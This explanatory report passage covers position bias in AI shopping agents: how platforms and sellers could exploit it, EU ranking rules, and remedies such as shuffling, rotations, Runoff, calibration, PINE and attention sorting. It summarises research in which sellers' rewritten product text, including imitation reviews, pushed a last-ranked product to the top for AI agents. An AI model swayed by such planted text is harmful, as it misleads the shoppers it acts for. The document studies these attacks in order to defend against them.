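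Paid placement also mattered less than Affonso's account suggests. The platform earned 0.15 for each level of a winning bid, and its income averaged 0.027, so at least four fifths of winners had bid nothing. A winning bid of 1 cost a seller 0.30, more than the two lowest-quality sellers made on a sale. Much of the harm may therefore come from the platform giving less weight to quality, rather than from low-quality sellers buying the top places.

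The loss also depends on the biases. Setting all the biases to 0.30 reduced the loss to 12.3%. Scaling them down to represent an agent with four times the original quality weight reduced it to 10.6%.

Affonso also tested fixed rankings and found that learning sellers helped shoppers when bids had a weight of up to 0.67, but greatly harmed them when bids alone set the order. He tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so he goes too far in concluding that any quality component in the ranking may be enough to protect shoppers. The test also measures only the sellers' contribution to the harm. When the platform learned too, its average weight on bids was about 0.7, and shoppers still lost 37.1%.

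The simulation shows how exploitation can arise without an agreement. If an agent relies on rank to find good products, its choices get worse when the platform stops ranking by quality. The 37.1% figure depends on an agent that barely responds to quality and a platform that earns nothing from ordinary sales, so it is not a forecast for real shoppers.

### How sellers can overcome a low position

Sellers can partly counter a bad ranking by changing their product text. Jin and colleagues rewrote the text of the last product on each list, without access to the models' internal workings. In tests across 15 product categories, the best method moved the product to first place in about 80% of trials and into the top five in 91%.

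These results apply to a seller willing to deceive, since some of the added text imitated reviews from people who had bought the product. The researchers also changed only one product at a time, so the results don't show what would happen if all ten sellers added such text. Only one product could rank first, and the models might respond differently to a list full of similar claims.

Rewriting a product's description honestly had a smaller effect in the mock shop. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system revise one product's description, told it not to invent features, and then showed the original and revised versions on the same 200 shuffled pages. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

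An honest seller can't count on better product text to make up for a bad position. Three quarters of the text revisions made no statistically significant difference, although one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. Moving one of eight identical products from the bottom-right corner to the best slot would raise its share by about 22 points with Claude.

False claims can also make an agent choose a product that fits the request less well. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created lists in which one product met every requirement and the others each missed one. They added signals such as a famous brand, a flash sale or high sales figures to one of the worse products. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the promoted product, even though they could identify the better one. The researchers deliberately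 kept the difference in quality small.

This gives a marketplace a commercial reason to police product text. If a seller in last place can reach the top by inventing reviews, other sellers have less reason to pay for a high position. A marketplace could therefore protect shoppers from misleading text while still profiting from the sale of positions that bias agents' choices.

### What limits exploitation

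The best slot to sell depends on which AI agent is shopping. On a page of identical products, the slot Claude Sonnet 4 chooses most often would get 27% of its purchases, but 12.4% of GPT-4.1's and only 8.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. An average slot gets 12.5%, so a seller who paid for Claude's most-chosen slot would gain nothing from the other two agents.

This protects shoppers only while the platform can't tell which agent is visiting. A platform that knows, perhaps because the agent connects through a developer account, could show each agent the options in a different order. It could also use the order that works best on whichever agent brings the most customers.

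Model updates can make a profitable order useless, as when Gemini's slight bias against the top row became a clear bias toward it, so a seller with a long contract for a slot could lose money. But a large platform can keep testing new orders. In Affonso's simulation, joint exploitation was well established after about 3,500 purchases on average. The agent's biases stayed fixed in that simulation, so it doesn't show how well a platform could keep up with frequent updates.

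A "Sponsored" label offers some protection, because it made all three models in the mock shop less likely to choose a product. The penalty cancelled about 11% of the top row's advantage for Claude, 24% for GPT-4.1 and 76% for Gemini. On a page of identical products, the label would reduce the best slot's share of Claude's choices from 27% to about 24%, still far above the 4.5% for the bottom-right corner. A label therefore deters paid placement only for some agents, and only if the shop includes it in what the agent reads.

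An agent can also reorder a list before its model chooses, or compare several shops. If one shop hides its best staplers, the agent may buy from another. Affonso's simulation has only one platform, so it leaves out this competition. Competition would restrain platforms less if most agents searched the same marketplace or kept the order it supplied.

None of these experiments took place in a live market, so they show that a platform or seller could exploit position bias, not that one has. An auditor could look for such exploitation by running the same searches for many products in a shop, both as a person and as an agent, and comparing the order of the results. This could reveal whether the shop treats agents differently. To find out whether higher commissions buy better positions, the auditor would also need to know what commission each seller pays, which usually only the platform and the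 sellers know.

### The rules on ranking

A 2019 EU regulation, usually called the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, already requires online marketplaces to tell sellers the main factors that determine ranking and how payments can affect it.

The European Commission has proposed repealing that regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The title of a revised draft from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still listed the regulation for repeal.

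The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). This position would repeal parts of the P2B Regulation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The repeal was still only a proposal at that point, because the Council can't make the change alone. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

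Repealing the P2B Regulation could also affect the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Act relies on the Regulation to define services such as search engines. He argues that legislators need to renegotiate the Act before the repeal.

The Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services more favourably than those of other companies, and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking these rules on Google Search and €430 million for a separate breach in its app store, according to its announcement, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The favoured services included shopping and hotels, according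 to the Washington Examiner's *EU fines Google $1 billion over antitrust violations* (2026). PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) reports that Google had 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

This case concerns Google's search results, not shopping agents, but it shows that regulators treat control over ranking as a source of market power. The same rule could apply if a gatekeeper put its own staplers first in a feed for agents. The rule fits less well when a marketplace promotes an outside seller that pays a higher commission, since the marketplace isn't favouring its own product, though the requirement for fair conditions might still apply.

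Consumer law deals with payment more directly. A 2019 amendment to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher rank. Its explanatory text says that payment can include a higher commission, so the platform in the stapler example would have to tell shoppers if the extra commission bought a better position.

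When an agent does the shopping, that disclosure may reach only the agent. Claude would see the "Sponsored" label, give it a little weight and perhaps never mention it to the user. The law would protect the user better if it required the assistant to pass the disclosure on, but it isn't clear whether the marketplace, the assistant's developer or both would be responsible for this.

Competition law may not stop platforms and sellers from exploiting order. Affonso notes that rules against collusion generally require evidence of an agreement or coordination, and the platform and sellers in his simulation neither agree nor coordinate. A regulator could instead hold the platform responsible for its own ranking, without having to show that the sellers were involved.

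Companies partly explain where their assistants' recommendations come from. According to Affonso's summary of their descriptions, Amazon's Rufus retrieves products and then reasons about them, ChatGPT searches across retailers and combines the results, and Google's AI Mode draws on a database of 50 billion listings. To judge whether someone could be exploiting the order, users would also need to know how the assistant sorts products before the model compares them, and whether sellers can pay to change that order.

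## Trials of corrections

A developer can use software around the model to reorder the options that a shop or search engine supplied, ask the question several times or adjust the model's answer. Whoever runs the model can also change how it processes a list.

The most thorough recent trials used decision models, which read a question and its options once and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers use them for quick choices inside larger systems, such as which tool an agent should call next. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared eight remedies on a small decision model they built from Qwen3-1.7B. They tested each question in as many orders as it had options, so that every option appeared once in every slot. On three datasets outside its training data, the uncorrected model averaged 59.5% accuracy but got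 47.1% of questions right in every tested order. The researchers call this 12.4-point gap the accuracy drop, and a perfect remedy would reduce it to zero.

This measure gets stricter as lists grow. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151. Some of that decline occurs because longer lists are tested in more orders. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right in each order would be right in all of 4 orders 96% of the time, but in all of 151 orders only 22% of the time.

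The flip rate, the share of answers that change after one shuffle, avoids this problem. Order does matter more in longer lists by this measure. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B sort banking queries by topic, and its flip rate rose from 4.7% with 2 options to 17.0% with 20.

### Shuffling the list

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options just before the model reads them. This takes almost no effort and stops a shop from selling a favoured slot. On a page of eight identical staplers, each seller would get 12.5% of purchases in the long run.

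But shuffling leaves each individual choice as arbitrary as before. At a temperature of zero, the agent in the earlier worked example always picks whichever stapler comes first. Shuffling would then split purchases evenly between A and B, even though the agent mildly prefers A. Yin and colleagues object to shuffling because it only randomises which option benefits. A seller with thousands of potential sales may find that acceptable, but it doesn't help a user who is buying one stapler.

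Shuffling also doesn't affect which products reach the list. If a shop expects agents to shuffle its results, it can fill the first page with products that pay a high commission.

### Repeating the question and averaging

A developer can show the model the same options in several orders and average the probabilities it gives each option. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and the average over all 24 is the same whatever order the list started in. Eight options would need 40,320 runs, so developers usually use rotations instead. With four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each option in each position once.

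In the four rotations of ABCD, A comes immediately before B three times, and B never comes immediately before A. If reading A first makes B look worse, averaging over the rotations keeps that effect. The 24 possible orders form six groups of four, and only orders in the same group share rotations. A list that arrives as ACBD can therefore produce a different winner from one that arrives as ABCD.

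The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are a better set of four. They also put each option in each slot once, and each option comes immediately before each of the others exactly once. They require no more runs, though they still cover only 4 of the 24 possible orders.

Huang and colleagues tested rotations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on four datasets of 3 to 20 options and a fifth similar one. The average flip rate fell from 13.2% to 6.6%. Their experiment on Qwen3-8B helps explain why flips remain. They scored each of 20 options alone, kept the three highest-scoring ones in place and shuffled the other 17. This changed 15.3% of the model's answers, compared with 17.8% for a full shuffle. A shop might therefore influence which of two good staplers an agent picks by rearranging the worse ones around them.

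The table shows what averaging achieved in the trial by Liu and colleagues, with median times on one graphics processor.

| Method | Accuracy drop | Time with 10 options | Time with 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 12.4 points | 36 ms | 41 ms |
| 2 random orders | 8.6 points | 47 ms | 81 ms |
| 4 random orders | 6.2 points | 49 ms | 135 ms |
| 8 random orders | 4.4 points | 81 ms | 268 ms |
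| All rotations | 5.0 points | 90 ms | 4,785 ms |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 0 points | 138 ms | 2,768 ms |

Each time the number of random orders doubled, the remaining drop shrank by a little under a third. Eight random orders did slightly better than a full set of rotations, even when the rotations required more runs. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because rotations keep most options in the same relative order.

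The result also depends on whether the developer averages the model's choices or its probabilities. Yin and colleagues point out that when two options are nearly tied, a model at a temperature of zero can pick whichever option comes first in both orders, which gives each option one vote. The probabilities contain more information. In the worked example, they average 60% for A, so A wins.

If a model doesn't report probabilities, a developer can estimate them by sampling many answers at a higher temperature, as Yin and colleagues recommend. It takes about 200 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from no preference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 800 runs for a 55% preference. If the agent is choosing between two staplers that closely matched, the extra runs could easily cost more than the better choice is worth.

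*IJev* (2026) repeats the rotations over several rounds, starting from an order based on a separate score for each option. This covers more of the possible orders, but the answer may still depend on the order. Later rounds can also reduce accuracy when the starting scores are nearly equal, as they might be for eight staplers of similar quality.

### Shortlisting before averaging

Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff, which narrows the list before rotating it. The model first scores each option alone, using a yes-or-no question. The software converts the scores into shares of the total and keeps the top options that together hold at least 99%, with a minimum of three. It then ranks the shortlist by score, shows the model every rotation of it and averages the results. Neither stage uses the original order. Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy for tool choice also starts with a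 filter, but it ends with a random draw instead of a comparison.

Runoff reduced GPT-6 Luna's flip rate to zero. Its accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 77.2% for full rotations and 75.4% for a single run. On two other commercial decision models, Jev 1.13 and Mercury Decide, about 1% of answers still flipped. Huang and colleagues attribute these remaining flips to the services, which can return different probabilities for identical requests.

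Runoff saves more reading over full rotation as the list grows. With 20 options, full rotation requires the agent to read 20 lists of 20, or 400 options in all. Runoff with a shortlist of four requires it to read each option once and then four lists of four, or 36 in all. With only three to six options, runoff was slightly slower than full rotation.

Its main weakness is that the first stage judges each option alone. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the shortlist left out the right answer 10% of the time, before the method had compared any options. The first stage could also drop a stapler that is good value only compared with the others.

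Huang and colleagues also used Runoff in an agent that operates a computer by choosing what to click. The number of tasks it completed, out of 316, rose from 21 to 27 with one model and from 9 to 14 with another. These are small gains on a low base. The comparison was with a single run per choice, so some of the improvement may have come from asking the model more questions, not from removing the effect of order.

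A model can have a flip rate of zero and still have position bias. In one variant, Huang and colleagues showed the model the shortlist once, ranked by score. No answers flipped, but accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% for the full method, probably because the model kept favouring whichever option ranked first. A developer could get the same flip rate by sorting every list alphabetically. The agent would pass any swap test because the software would restore the alphabetical order, but it would still favour the same sellers every time.

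### Tournaments of pairs

Comparing options two at a time allows full balance with only two runs per pair, one for each order. For eight products, comparing every product with every other takes 28 pairs and 56 runs. A knockout tournament takes only seven pairs and 14 runs.

A knockout tournament introduces a new order effect, because the winner can depend on which products are paired first. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With three products, one has to skip the first round, and that product wins the tournament. Comparing every pair avoids this but ends in a three-way tie.

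*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two written answers. Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, raised accuracy from 64.8% to 65.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 60.9% to 61.3% for Qwen1.5-7B. These gains are small and require twice as many judgments. The test covered only single pairs, so it doesn't show how a whole tournament would perform.

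### Dividing out the preference for a slot

Calibration corrects the probabilities after the model has produced them. A developer estimates the model's prior for each slot, meaning the share it would give that slot regardless of content, and divides it out:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}(o) \propto \frac{p_{\text{observed}}(o)}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{slot of } o)}$$

Zheng and colleagues introduced PriDe in 2023 to correct models' bias toward particular option letters in multiple-choice questions. The model answers a small sample of the questions, typically 5%, with the options in several orders. The effects of content cancel out across these orders, which leaves an estimate of the model's prior preference for each letter. PriDe uses this estimate to correct the answers to the remaining questions, which the model needs to answer only once each.

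In the worked example, the agent has a position term of 0.90 in log-odds, which corresponds to a prior of 71% for the first slot and 29% for the second. Suppose the agent compares two new staplers and gives 65% to C, which is listed first, and 35% to D. Dividing by the prior gives 0.65/0.71 = 0.92 for C and 0.35/0.29 = 1.21 for D. Rescaled to add to one, these become 43% and 57%, so the correction changes the choice from C to D.

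This correction works only if the new pair has the same position effect as the sample. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first of two good options but the second of two bad ones. Suppose the agent gives the first of two equally poor staplers a 29% probability because it favours the second slot. Dividing by a prior estimated from good staplers would worsen the bias by lowering that probability to 14%.

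In the trial by Liu and colleagues, PriDe increased the accuracy drop from 12.4 to 14.1 points. A version that used labelled answers to fit a separate adjustment for each slot left the drop almost unchanged, at 12.5. Most of PriDe's harm came from a dataset with 60 options and 200 questions, where a 5% sample is ten questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that their model's order effects vary from question to question, so one correction for all questions can't remove them.

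Their model was an unfavourable case for calibration. They had spread the right answers evenly over the slots in its training data, so it may have had little general preference for any slot. Calibration might do more for a model such as Claude Sonnet 4, which strongly favoured the top row in the mock shop. But calibration also needs option probabilities, which an agent that writes out its choice may not provide. When Wang and colleagues applied an older form of calibration to written answers, the output was nonsense.

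### Changing what the options can draw on

Another approach is to make the model itself ignore order, which it could in principle do by sorting any list into a standard order internally. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a causal transformer made only of attention layers can't learn to undo a shuffle. Removing the causal mask makes this possible, and in the experiments it raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. This suggests changing the mask, but the proof doesn't rule out solutions that keep it, because real models have other components and undoing the shuffle is only one way to ignore order.

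Wang and colleagues do this with a method called PINE, which works on an existing model without retraining:

1. Each option can draw on all the others, including those listed after it. Words within an option still draw only on earlier words, so that its text keeps its meaning.
2. For each option, the method calculates how relevant the others are to it, using attention scores without positional encoding.
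3. It then assigns new positions for the attention calculation. The option doing the reading counts as last, and the most relevant of the others count as nearest to it.

None of these steps uses the original order of the options. Wang and colleagues prove that if every layer follows the steps, the model's output is the same for every order. The guarantee covers only the pieces of text that the developer marks as interchangeable.

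PINE reportedly raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 78.9% to 87.6%, but this probably overstates the gain. The 78.9% baseline was measured with the answers in random order. Without PINE, the same model scored 87.8% when the better answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second, so a random mixture should score about 84%. Measured from there, the gain would be about 3.5 points. For Llama-3-8B, the same comparison reduces a reported gain of 8.1 points to almost nothing. The unexplained low baseline also makes the small gains from asking in both orders less certain.

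PINE took about twice as long as the ordinary model with two options and eight times as long with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code, so a provider could probably make it faster. PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary model with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20.

Tree attention is faster because the model processes each option using only the question and that option's own text. All the options start from the same position number, and a final token uses the question and all the options to produce the choice. Liu and colleagues found that adding tree attention to their finished model eliminated the accuracy drop but lowered average accuracy from 59.5% to 58.6%. A model that used tree attention throughout training scored 59.0%, which wasn't significantly below the original. Running times rose by less than 10% on short questions and by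 45% on long texts.

The two studies differ on whether separating the options does harm. Wang and colleagues tried a similar method on RewardBench, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.7%. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model can often judge whether a topic label fits a bank customer's query without looking at the other labels, but judging two long answers requires comparing them in detail. Choosing between similar staplers probably also requires a detailed comparison, so the good results for tree attention may not carry over to shopping.

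Separating the options completely is clearly harmful. When Liu and colleagues had their model process each option separately from both the other options and the question, accuracy fell to 48.8%. The model did especially badly on questions that asked which option was *not* true.

Tree attention gives two listings with identical text identical scores, and software that looks for the highest score often returns the first one it finds. The developer has to break these ties at random, or the code will reintroduce the preference for the first slot.

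An order-invariant model can also be less accurate than an order-sensitive one. Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention scored 66.2% in every order. The similarly sized d3-mini, which is sensitive to order, averaged 74.5% and answered 67.7% of questions correctly in every order tested. The two models had different training data, but a user who wants correct answers would have more reason to choose d3-mini.

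### Sorting by attention

Attention sorting uses a model's recency effect instead of removing it. The software measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the list and runs the model again. It usually repeats this several times, because a relevant document in a bad position may not get enough attention to reach the end in one step.

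Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested a method that needs less computation: correcting the attention scores for position, then sorting the documents once. They estimated how much attention an irrelevant document typically gets at each position and subtracted that amount from the score of the document there. The table shows how often two models found the answer in about 28,000 tokens of text.

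| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference to the first model, which was already close to its maximum after one ordinary sort. It closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five for the second model, which has a severe recency effect. Position bias in the attention scores is therefore not the only reason that repeated sorting helps.

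An automated research system designed and ran this study and wrote most of the paper, with people reviewing it. The study covers only two old models. The system tuned the correction on the same questions it used for the final test, which should have made the correction look better than it is. This makes the correction's failure to match five sorts more convincing.

Attention sorting suits a search for one relevant document among many irrelevant ones. It could backfire when every option is acceptable, as in a list of eight decent staplers. If a listing gets extra attention only because it comes first, sorting moves it to the end, where a model with a recency effect would favour it again.

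### Training on shuffled options

A provider can also train a model on each question several times, with the options in a new order each time, so that an option's position no longer predicts the answer. After this training, the model needs to run only once for each choice.

Liu and colleagues tested this with two and four passes through 891,107 examples. The models they compared included one that made four passes with the options in the same order each time.

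| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 59.5% | 12.4 points |
| Two passes, new orders | 58.7% | 11.8 points |
| Four passes, new orders | 57.1% | 12.0 points |
| Four passes, same orders | 56.9% | 16.8 points |

After four passes through the data, the drop was 4.8 points smaller when the options were reshuffled on each pass than when their order was fixed. But repeating the data made the drop larger, probably through overfitting, and this cancelled most of the benefit of shuffling. A provider with enough data could avoid the problem by using each question once. However, the uncorrected model was still sensitive to order, even though it had trained on right answers spread evenly over the slots.

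Stronger forms of this training penalise a model when its answer changes with the order of the options, or concentrate on the orders in which it does worst. Liu and colleagues describe these methods but didn't test them, so their results don't show the most that training can do.

### Who can apply each remedy

| Remedy | What it requires | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again with the list reversed | A copy of the list | User |
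| Shuffling, rotations or pairs | Control of what the model reads | Developer |
| Calibration or Runoff | A probability for each option | Developer, with some models |
| PINE, tree attention or attention sorting | Access to the model's internals | Provider, or a developer who runs an open model |
| Training on shuffled options | The ability to train the model | Provider, or a developer who fine-tunes a model |

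Users of shopping assistants have the fewest ways to correct for order bias, because the assistant usually gathers the list of options itself and may not show it to them. Telling the assistant to ignore position did little to reduce the bias in the mock shop. More reasoning often helps, and Li and colleagues call it a general but costly remedy. A decision model can't use this remedy because it answers without writing anything.

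Developers can do much more without the provider's help, but these remedies all work only on options the agent already has. Shuffling can't help an agent that pays for the first acceptable offer, because it pays before it has any later offers.

### What is left without the order effect

Removing position bias doesn't reveal a hidden true preference. In the worked example, the agent without its position term would choose A 62% of the time. If the two staplers were identical, it would choose each half the time, and averaging would give no reason to prefer either. In a real shop, the text of nearly equal products always differs. Once order no longer decides the choice, a familiar brand or a line of praise may decide it instead, and this can be just as irrelevant to the user.

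Resolving a near-tie takes more information from the user, so it is useful to detect one. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Huang and colleagues grouped 20-option questions by the share Qwen3-8B gave its top option when it scored each option alone. Shuffling the options changed more than a third of the answers when that share was below 80%, and 7% when it was at least 99.9%. Yet when the model read the whole list, its average confidence in its answer was at least 93% in every group.

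Yin and colleagues suggest reviewing a choice further when it shows an order effect. A developer could run a swap test on each list and accept the answer if both runs give the same one. If they differ, the agent could ask the user what matters most, or apply a rule such as choosing the cheaper product. The test takes two runs per list, and it will miss some choices that would change only in a third order.

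Corrections can also discard useful information. The shop in an earlier example listed the better of two similar-looking products first 70% of the time. If the agent's software shuffles that list, or the model can't tell which product came first, the agent picks the better product only half the time.

A developer can keep a shop's ranking by writing it into each listing, for example as "ranked first by the shop for reliability". The rank then stays with the product wherever it appears, and the agent can weigh it against the price and the reviews. The developer still has to decide whether to trust the ranking, because a shop that sells its top places can also sell written ranks.
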